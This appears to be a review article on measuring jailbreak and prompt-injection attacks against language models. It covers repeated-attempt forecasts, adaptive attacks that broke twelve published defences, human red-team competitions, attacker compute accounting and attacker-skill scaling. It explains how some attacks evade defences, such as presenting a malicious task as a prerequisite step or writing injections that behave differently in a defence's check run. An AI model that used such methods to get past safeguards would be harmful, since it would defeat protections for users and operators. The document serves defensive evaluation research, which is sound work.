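Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, asking how to make it. The model was helpful-only, meaning it was trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. When they used 900 prompts to forecast *p* for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful but coarse, because an attacker who sends the worst prompt 1,000 times has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once if *p* is 0.01%, and a 63% chance if it is 0.1%.

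Checking for one fixed answer also misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast whether any prompt would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate *p* for a single prompt when harmful answers are very rare. The researchers make an unsafe version of the target, which gives harmful answers often, and sample from that instead. They then weight each answer by the real target's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1% of the time and the real target gives it one time in a million, that answer gets a weight of 1/10,000. This method needs far fewer samples than sampling the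 real target until it fails.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts at up to about a thousand times the size of the original test. They think the method would extend to the billions of queries that a popular model receives, but say checking this is intractable. Published checks of repeated attempts at one goal stop at about 10,000 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that with 10,000 samples per problem they could not measure a *p* below one in 10,000, so they could not check their forecasts for the goals that matter most to a very persistent attacker.

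### When the attempts are not alike

All these forecasts assume that attempts are interchangeable, which may not be true even in a simple attack. Suppose one in ten variations of a prompt works 10% of the time and the others never work, so that *p* averages 1%. An attacker who sends 100 different variations has a 63% chance of success. An attacker who also makes 100 attempts, but with a single variation picked at random, has only about a 10% chance, because nine in ten variations never work. Attacker models that keep returning to the same idea waste attempts in a similar way.

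Later attempts can also be more effective than earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks like PAIR, because *p* changes as the attacker revises its prompts. Jones and colleagues also test only attackers who don't adapt.

The target may change too. If a provider blocks an attacker after 200 attempts, a *p* of 0.1% gives an 18% chance of success, rather than the 63% for 1,000 attempts. A new version of the model or a different temperature setting changes *p* itself. Feng and colleagues warn that *α* and *β* describe one combination of goals, attacker, target and judge, so a tester who changes any of these has to estimate them again. SABER's confidence intervals reflect the uncertainty in estimating *α*, assuming the Beta distribution is correct, and don't cover such changes.

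A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, as an attacker's successes do. If the target refuses every time but the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand, a test with 1,000 attempts per goal will report jailbreaks on 63% of the goals. Biroli hand-checked a sample of answers flagged by the main judge in those experiments and estimated that only 14% of its flags were correct. On the 20 hardest requests, just 2 of the 97 answers that this judge alone had flagged were harmful. Its false-alarm rate there was about 1.4%, enough to produce a false jailbreak on 76% of such goals within 100 attempts. When two judges had to agree, 39 of the 400 goals were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts on the smaller Qwen model. The main judge alone had reported all 400 broken. Biroli's formula also forecast well under the stricter rule, though it predicted much lower success rates.

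Finally, each forecast covers only one attack method. An estimate of ASR@10,000 for misspellings applies to an attacker who sends misspelled requests 10,000 times and tries nothing else. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker could instead start with ADV-LLM's suffixes, which work for more goals in the first few attempts, and then switch to misspellings for the remaining goals.

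## How much does it matter that the attacker can adapt?

An attacker who gives up on one method and switches to another is adapting, which the forecasts of repeated attempts leave out. Researchers use the word "adaptive" for at least three things an attacker can do:

- Adapt to responses. The attacker sees the target's answer, or just learns whether the attempt worked, and chooses the next attempt accordingly. PAIR does this.
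- Adapt to the design. The attacker knows how the defence works and builds an attack to get round it. This needn't take any queries, since someone who has read about a filter can write an attack for it before touching the system.
- Retrain. The attacker model's own weights change in the light of its results, usually through reinforcement learning.

The definitions in the literature don't agree. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, let every attacker know the whole defence apart from secret credentials, and call an attacker adaptive only if it can also query the target and revise. Nasr and colleagues reserve the word for attackers who change their strategy to counter a defence's design. (Cryptographers have a similar problem with CCA1 and CCA2.)

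| Test | Adapts to responses | Adapts to the design | Retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | No | No, if the attacks are older than the defence | No |
| Generic attack, such as PAIR with its usual settings | Yes | No | No |
| Generic attacker trained against the defended model | Yes, at least in training | Only through what it picks up from results | Yes |
| Tailored attack | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |

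*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), an example of the third row, trains a new attacker against each defended model.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 recent defences. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

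The researchers used four attack methods. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attempts, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after at most 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model trained on 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. It also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, so it adapted in all three ways. The researchers tried the gradient attack, GCG, on only one defence because they consider such attacks unreliable on language models. The fourth method was a competition for human attackers.

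Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does office tasks with simulated tools such as email and chat, and the attacker plants instructions in what the tools return. The table gives the automated results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
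| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective text to the prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
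| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters the text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the text | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters the text | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
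| MELON | Runs the model again with a dummy request and looks for the same actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Many of the successful attacks presented the malicious task as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's own task. Repeating the user's request, as Prompt Sandwiching does, doesn't help against that, because the malicious task looks like a step in carrying out the request.

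A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark may be due to the underlying model rather than the defence. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without, so the defence barely helped even before the attacker adapted. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence.

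GPT-5 Mini was also more resistant to the search attack, which succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting does seem to have stopped a fair number of attacks on this model. They expect a larger budget to raise the success rate.

MELON shows most clearly how much it helps an attacker to know the defence's design, because it relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without being told about MELON, because some of its attempts happened to work only in the real run. With full knowledge of the defence, the attacker model soon wrote attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Knowing the design removed about four-fifths of the failures, but the attack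 already succeeded most of the time by adapting to responses alone.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and kept roughly to the benchmark its designers had used. PIGuard's 71% comes from a search for injections that hijack an office assistant, while the 100% for Circuit Breakers comes from a trained attacker seeking harmful answers. PIGuard, which appears stronger, also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

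The rates also don't predict how ordinary attackers would do. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computation, and they showed the search attacker each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. Their reinforcement-learning attacker started from a closed model with no safety training, which most people can't get. On the other hand, the search attack seldom needed all 800 queries it was allowed. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. A patient person could send that many by hand, though their queries might not be as good.

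The sample also leaves out an important type of defence, systems such as CaMeL that fix the assistant's plan from the user's request before the assistant reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues skipped these because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the cases they chose. They also noted that such systems suit only some tasks and make the assistant less useful.

### The human attackers

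More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as it read the injections. They didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence, so they could adapt to its responses but not, at least knowingly, to the system's design. They still produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

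The search attack and the human competition had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. These figures compare many people's attempts with a single run of the search, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may therefore have come from having so many different people try.

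The share of human submissions that succeeded is a poor guide to a defence's strength, because the scoring rewarded short attacks. People who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, and each could count as another success. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 29% without it, but this doesn't show that Spotlighting helps attackers.

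### Learning, or just more tries?

AgentDojo's fixed attack uses one template, while the search attack gets up to 800 tries. The difference between their success rates therefore reflects both the search attack's ability to learn and its larger number of attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark listed at ICML 2026, partly separates these two effects.

The benchmark has 21 scenarios. In one, the target decides which papers a conference should accept, the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers, and the attack succeeds if a paper with scores below the threshold gets in. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and has access to its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the target starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in every pairing. Each pairing ran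 each scenario five times, for 945 runs in all. The table gives the share of runs in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

(In the abstract on the conference's website, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for round 15, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

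Across all three targets, 0.3% of runs succeeded in the first round and 11.4% by the fifteenth and last, so a test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing. More rounds also mean more attempts, which would raise the success rate even if the attackers learned nothing. But fifteen independent attempts with a 0.3% chance each would produce at least one success less than 5% of the time, which suggests that the attackers were learning. That calculation is shaky because the 0.3% rests on only three successes.

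Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, compared with none of 36 for attackers that couldn't, under the same limit of 15 attempts. This is strong evidence that memory matters, at least for these models and tasks, though 11 of the 13 successes came with Claude Opus 4.6 attacking. The reason is less clear. A model with no record of its earlier attempts may write much the same opening 15 times, so some of the benefit of memory could come from avoiding repetition.

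Memory can help the target too. In another experiment with Opus as the attacker, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the target could remember the earlier rounds. So an attacker who has to stay in one conversation would probably do worse than one who can keep opening new chats.

### How little feedback is enough

Someone who plants an injection in a hotel review can't read the assistant's replies, but if the injection redirects payments, they can count the payments that arrive. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker model roughly this much feedback. The model is given only the number of users' tasks an injection hijacked, not which defence is in place. It makes six revisions, and before each one it has to guess the type of defence from these scores and general knowledge of the published types.

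On GPT-4o-mini, this raised success against PIGuard from 0% under the fixed attack to 28%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 13% to 33%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, success against PIGuard reached only 4.6%. Some defences that restrict the assistant's actions, and don't depend on recognising suspicious text, held up much better. Success against Progent and ROPE stayed at or below 11% in every category of task, and CaMeL gave the best protection overall, though on most models it also interfered most with ordinary work. (Ma also led the design of ROPE.)

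Against some weak defences, AutoDojo's adaptive attacker did worse than the fixed attack. An attacker who can adapt should never do worse, because they can always use the fixed attack. AutoDojo prevents this by requiring the final injection to differ from its starting examples. Testers can avoid the problem by counting a case as broken if either the fixed or the adaptive attack succeeds.

Retraining doesn't automatically make an attacker stronger. Ma and colleagues gave two attackers trained by reinforcement learning the same number of tries at the target as AutoDojo. With no defence in place, AutoDojo succeeded 52% of the time and the best of four earlier methods 23%. The comparison favours AutoDojo because it started from injections produced by one of the trained attackers, and because six revisions' worth of tries isn't much to train on. OpenAI's GPT-Red was trained on a larger scale.

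An attacker can also carry lessons from one goal to the next without changing its weights. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 copies of an attacker model work in teams, share notes and draw on a written list of strategies. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon attacked the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list. The attackers succeeded on 65% of goals within 150 queries when the list stayed empty, and on 95% when they could add each new successful strategy for use on later goals. A tester who wipes the attacker's notes after every goal would miss this improvement.

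In the same study, fewer than 1% of fixed attacks carried over from a large human competition succeeded against recent Gemini models, while the adaptive swarm succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon on 13% of goals within 150 queries and 34% within its full budget of 320. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the swarm only had to trigger an action unrelated to the user's request, which could be harmless, and the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model.

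Some defences have largely withstood adaptive attacks. A defence trained by He and colleagues checks each action against the user's request, and six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an ordinary program that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a test described as adaptive is not necessarily hard. Ma and colleagues note that in 2020 researchers broke thirteen image-classifier defences that had already undergone adaptive evaluations. For defences that restrict actions, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a tougher protocol, in which the attacker knows the exact policy and optimizes against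 it.

### What fixed attacks are still good for

Designers of defences have reasonable grounds for using fixed attacks, including cost. He et al. ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because running adaptive attacks on all of them would have been too expensive. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 22% under fixed attacks and 42% under adaptive ones, but some of that increase may come from the choice of the 40 cases, which were all already known to be vulnerable.

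Fixed attacks also test every defence in the same way. An adaptive attacker writes different attacks for each defence, and may get lucky against one of them. Other researchers often can't repeat an adaptive test either. Kurakin and colleagues note that most developers of adaptive attackers keep their code or models private for fear of misuse.

Testing defences against a common set of attacks is particularly useful for measuring how much each defence reduces a model's ability to do ordinary tasks. The threat model in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) covers only attacks chosen independently of the defended model. Its training method cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on a small Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell by one percentage point. An earlier method, SecAlign++, gave the same protection, but the share of tasks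 completed fell by seven points. That is a fair reason to prefer the new method against known attacks, but it doesn't show which method would last longer against someone trying to break it.

Some real attackers only copy attacks they find. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and a fixed test measures that protection directly. A bad result on a fixed test is also informative, as it was when NIST tried published jailbreaks on DeepSeek's models.

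Developers can also keep a set of successful attacks and rerun it after each change to the model, as a regression check. But when Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times each on the same model, only 67% of the replays worked. So if a third of the old attacks fail after a change, the change may have fixed nothing. Developers can check by also replaying the attacks several times on the old version and comparing the two success rates.

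Comparing different models is harder, because the same sequences worked only 12% of the time on models other than the one they had beaten. A stored collection will therefore tend to make the model its attacks were found on look worse than its rivals. Drawing on many sources should reduce this bias. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, 2026) compares 34 models using a benchmark built from 194,331 crowdsourced attacks. Better reasoning was associated with better security, but larger size was not.

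A fixed set of public attacks becomes less useful for comparing models over time, because developers can train on it. A fall in the success rate from 10% to 1% may mean that the model is safer, or only that it was trained on those attacks. Once every new model scores close to zero, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) partly avoids these problems by combining fixed and adaptive tests. It tries a stored injection first and lets an attacker model revise it only if it fails. A tester can then report the success rate before and after revision for the same cases, which shows whether an improvement on the old attacks holds when the attacker can adapt.

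## How should the attacker's computing power be counted?

An adaptive attacker does much of its work between queries, and a query budget doesn't measure that work. Two attackers who each send 100 queries may differ a thousandfold in the computing power they use.

The usual estimate counts floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of a language model's work. A model with *N* parameters (its weights) needs about 2*NL* operations to process or generate *L* tokens, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A target with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 trillion operations to generate a 250-token answer. Suppose an attacker model with 100 billion parameters reasoned for 20,000 tokens before writing the prompt. That reasoning would take about 4,000 trillion operations, though the target's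 provider would see only one short query.

GCG, the gradient attack, instead uses most of its computing to try out candidate replacements. Calculating the gradient takes only about as much computing as three ordinary runs of the model. With 128 candidates and a 100-token prompt, one step on the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 210 trillion operations.

Training an attacker model uses computing power before the attack begins. It takes about 6*NL* operations for a model with *N* parameters and *L* training tokens, so training a 7-billion-parameter attacker on 100 million tokens takes some 4 million trillion operations, not counting the target's answers. All of these count toward a single goal if the attacker has only one, but spread over a million goals they come to 4 trillion each, the same as one answer from the target.

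### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | How often the provider could notice the attacker | Drafting, reasoning and training between queries |
| Tokens | The length of prompts, answers and reasoning | The size of the model that processes them |
| Operations | Computation by different models, on one scale | Human work, memory limits and the risk of detection |
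| Money | What the attacker gives up, including wages if the tester counts them | Free or stolen access; it also changes with prices |
| Hours | Whether an attack fits a deadline | How many machines or people work in parallel |

*Fair ASR* argues for counting queries to the target model, which it calls target calls. Every black-box attack has to make them, and outsiders can count them exactly but can only guess how many operations a closed model performs. Queries also expose the attacker to rate limits and account suspensions, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can carry very different risks.

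The paper still counts calls to the attacker model separately, and its results show that an attack can make few calls to the target but many to the attacker model. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and wraps it in a scenario, succeeded on 98.7% of goals on average across five targets and needed only 3.9 target calls per goal. But it may rewrite a draft many times before sending it, so it made far more calls to its attacker model than some other attacks did. No attack that used an attacker model made the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success.

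The unit also affects which attack is best. Biroli considers an attacker who sends *N* variations of a request and samples *M* answers to each. If every answer costs the same, the attacker should take only one answer per variation, because further answers to the same variation add less and less. In operations, though, a new variation costs extra, since the computer has to process the prompt once before it can write any answers to it. If that processing costs as much as *r* answers, the total cost is

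*N* × (*r* + *M*).

For Biroli's fitted curve, the best *M* is then 1.3 when *r* is 0.1, 4.3 when *r* is 1, and 9.1 when *r* is 4. So an attacker trying to save electricity should resend each prompt a few times, while one trying to stay within a query limit should never resend.

A count of operations can also miss work done earlier. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* notes that several well-known automated attacks start from prepared prompts or suffixes, which hides part of the work they require. Operation counts also don't translate directly into what hardware can do. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips.

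*The “Bubble” of Risk*, a Princeton CITP study of AI hacking agents, calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" measure of what an attacker can add to a model. That seems fair, provided the tester also reports the number of queries.

### Risk-compute curves

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares three attacks by the number of operations they use. The attacks are GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight templates such as role-play or an encoded request. Each attack got at most ten steps per goal, on 200 goals from HarmBench. The count includes generating the target's answers, rewriting by the attacker model, computing GCG's gradients and testing its candidates, and the judge model's evaluation of every answer.

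A risk-compute curve has one point for each limit on the number of steps, from one to ten. The point's height is the share of goals achieved within that limit. Its horizontal position is the average number of operations used per goal, where counting for each goal stops at the first success. The main summary figure is the amount of computation at which the curve reaches 50%.

Their clearest experiment compares versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The base version has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example conversations, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table gives the trillions of operations needed to reach 50%, with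 the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Version | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

Resistance rises sharply with SFT and then falls with further training. After RLVR, the templates needed half as much computation as after SFT. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the DPO data contained few attacks and that RLVR's rewards may have made careful refusals a lower priority, though they didn't test either explanation. Success rates alone show the same decline, but measuring computation also shows the gap between attacks. On the base version, all three attacks succeeded every time, yet GCG needed six times as much computation as the templates.

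"Not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough. GCG in its original form evaluates 200 times as many candidates as this version did.

Safety training also had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model. Training it with reinforcement learning to resist jailbreaks lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. GCG probably did better because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish.

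For the safety-trained version, the computing power needed to reach a 50% success rate with templates also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. Harassment took the most and cybercrime the least. On JailbreakBench, a second set of goals with different categories, the range was about threefold. An average over all goals would therefore overstate the computing power needed by someone who only wants help with hacking.

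How computing power is counted affects some of the results. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models in the study, which differ fifteenfold in size, the computation needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for the templates. Much of GCG's rise comes from running a larger model many times at every step. The templates' total appears to grow so little partly because it includes the judge's computation. The smallest model needs at most about 0.3 trillion operations per answer, so the judge, which is sixteen times as large, must account for most of the 8.2 trillion that the template attack used there. A real attacker could read the answers instead of using a judge. The success rates still support the conclusion that size helps more against GCG, whose success rate fell from 99% to 73%, than against templates, whose rate fell from 99% to 94%.

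PAIR's compute figures are more doubtful, because the judge reads the attacker's rewritten request but not the original goal. In one of the paper's examples, the goal was to download pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the attacker model was asking how to share open-source software, the target explained how, and the judge recorded a jailbreak.

Other studies suggest that extra computation soon brings little benefit. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks in operations and fitted curves that rise and then level off as computation increases. Attacks that rewrite prompts tended to need less computation than those that optimize text mathematically. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the tree-search attack TAP succeeded 477 times against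 Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at its first step. The most effective attack on the newest model in that study made no revisions. However, each curve describes only one method, and an attacker who has exhausted that method can try another.

### Is an expensive attack a form of security?

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) proposed limiting the simulated attacker's computational budget. Any test needs some limit on the attacker, and limits on how much the input may be changed make little sense for chatbots. They estimated that GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, and concluded that a defence which "dramatically increases this budget is of value".

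One of their defences, a filter that blocks garbled text, caught nearly all of GCG's suffixes. When the researchers made the attack favour more natural text, the attack could no longer both get past the filter and jailbreak the model reliably. The filter also flagged up to about one in ten ordinary prompts, which would be too many for most products. As a precedent, the researchers mention an image-classification defence that nobody had broken at the time, although there were hints from analyses that it was insecure and merely took too much computing power to attack.

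Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers plenty of computing power when they broke the 12 defences. They accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack needs, as it does in cryptography. But they say a defence doesn't provide "true complexity-theoretic security" if a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run AI models) can break it in 24 hours.

The two cases differ in the size of the gap between the attacker's work and the honest user's. Suppose the cluster has 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each. A day's attack costs $48,000, which an intelligence agency could easily afford but a curious teenager could not. If the same cluster could test a billion billion keys a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the honest user's. That exponential gap lets cryptographers aim for security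 against every attacker limited to polynomial time, but no known defence for chatbots has a similar gap.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues are right that cost matters below that level. An attacker who expects to gain $500 won't knowingly spend $48,000, and real attackers have budgets. Their argument is weaker on how to measure the cost. The price of one attack is only an upper limit on the price of the cheapest attack, and a better method can lower it suddenly. Soon after their paper appeared, PAIR was jailbreaking Vicuna, one of the models they had used, for under three cents per success. PAIR produces ordinary sentences, which a filter for garbled text is unlikely to block.

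Attackers may also have cheaper routes than the one tested. As Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out, someone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals and needs no jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A strong defence on one model then deters only those who need that model. A jailbreak that works repeatedly can also be shared. If it cost $48,000 to find and 10,000 people use it, the cost is $4.80 per person.

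### The same attack two years later

The cost of computing also falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

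If attack costs fell at the same rate, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost 10,000/13², or about $59, in two years. That assumption is very uncertain, because the estimates vary enormously even for ordinary AI work.

| Estimate | Fall per year | $10,000 after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | $59 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | $400 to $100 |
| Roodman and Bye, for a score first reached two years earlier | 4.7-fold | About $450 |
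| Zhu, price adjusted for quality | About 2.1-fold | About $2,300 |
| Zhu, price per completed task | None | $10,000 |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also tracks the price of a given benchmark score. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that posted prices have fallen more slowly after adjusting for model quality, and that the price a buyer pays per completed task has not fallen recently. Reasoning models use so many more tokens that they have cancelled out the lower price per token. The same could happen with an attacker model that reasons at length before every attempt.

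Unlike a benchmark, a jailbreak's target can also change. A developer may replace the model or add filters within two years, which could make the old attack useless. The calculation fits best where the defence stays the same, as with an open model that people have already downloaded. It also covers only computing, so any part of the $10,000 that pays for a skilled person's time may not get cheaper.

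Costs could also fall faster than 13-fold a year if somebody finds a better attack, as happened with PAIR. A cryptographer who expected attacks to become 169 times cheaper could compensate by lengthening the key by eight bits, but a chatbot's developer has no such adjustment and would have to test the system again.

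## How far does the attacker model's skill limit what a test finds?

More computing power only helps an attacker who knows how to use it. Cryptographic definitions don't need to specify the attacker's skill, because they cover every attacker within the limits they set, including the most skilled. An automated red-teaming test uses one attacker, so its result depends on how skilled that attacker is.

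Write S(A) for the success rate of the attacker in the test, and S(*t*, *q*) for the highest success rate that any attacker could reach with running time *t* and *q* queries. Then

S(*t*, *q*) = S(A) + shortfall.

The shortfall is what A misses through lack of skill. Nobody can measure it directly, since that would take the best possible attacker, but a tester can find a minimum by running a better attacker under the same limits. If the better attacker's success rate is 40 points higher, A's shortfall was at least 40 points.

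Threat models for language models tend to specify the attacker's access and queries but not skill. Even the detailed threat model in *ContextualJailbreak*, which gives the attacker a model to write its attempts, doesn't specify how good that model has to be.

### Six hundred pairs of models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 29 targets included the same open models and closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, so the results would reflect ability rather than willingness.

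The researchers used four attack methods: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which has the attacker model apply different persuasion strategies without revising anything. Each method had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 goals in HarmBench. A separate judge scored every attempt afterwards, and a goal counted as achieved if any attempt worked. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics.

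An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report the rank correlation as above 0.88 in their introduction and above 0.84 in their results. Both can be true, but 0.84 is the safer figure to quote. A rank correlation only measures whether higher-scoring models are also better attackers, not whether the relationship is linear. The correlation fell to 0.67 with PAIR alone, so some of the regularity comes from taking the best result of several methods.

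To measure the effect of target capability, the researchers took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that. A sigmoid (S-shaped) curve accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83). This figure excludes four early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict.

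They also fitted a curve to each target separately. With *a* and *t* as the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, and logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the curve is

logit(ASR) = *k* × (logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)) + *b*.

The slope *k* shows how much a more capable attacker gains, and *b* determines the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. For Qwen2.5-72B as the target, *k* is 2.05 and *b* is 2.83, which gives these predictions:

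| Attacker | MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success on Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | 14% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.21 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.62 | 94% |

Every row uses the same target, goals and limit on attempts. If a tester used Vicuna-7B and reported 27%, that figure would be at least 67 percentage points too low.

### Does MMLU-Pro measure skill?

An attacker model's MMLU-Pro score is a reasonable rough guide to how often its attacks succeed. Capable models score well on nearly everything, so almost any other test of general ability also correlates with attack success. The correlation was strongest for the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight, but they acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

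A weak model may also fail because of formatting rather than poor ideas, since the methods require attempts in a fixed format and the researchers counted any attempt in the wrong format as a failure. They also tested whether skill at judging answers matters by running PAIR with two fixed attackers and a range of judges. A better judge helped pick out the best attempt, but made almost no difference to whether any of the 25 attempts worked. So an attacker needs to be a good judge if they have only one chance, but not if they can try everything.

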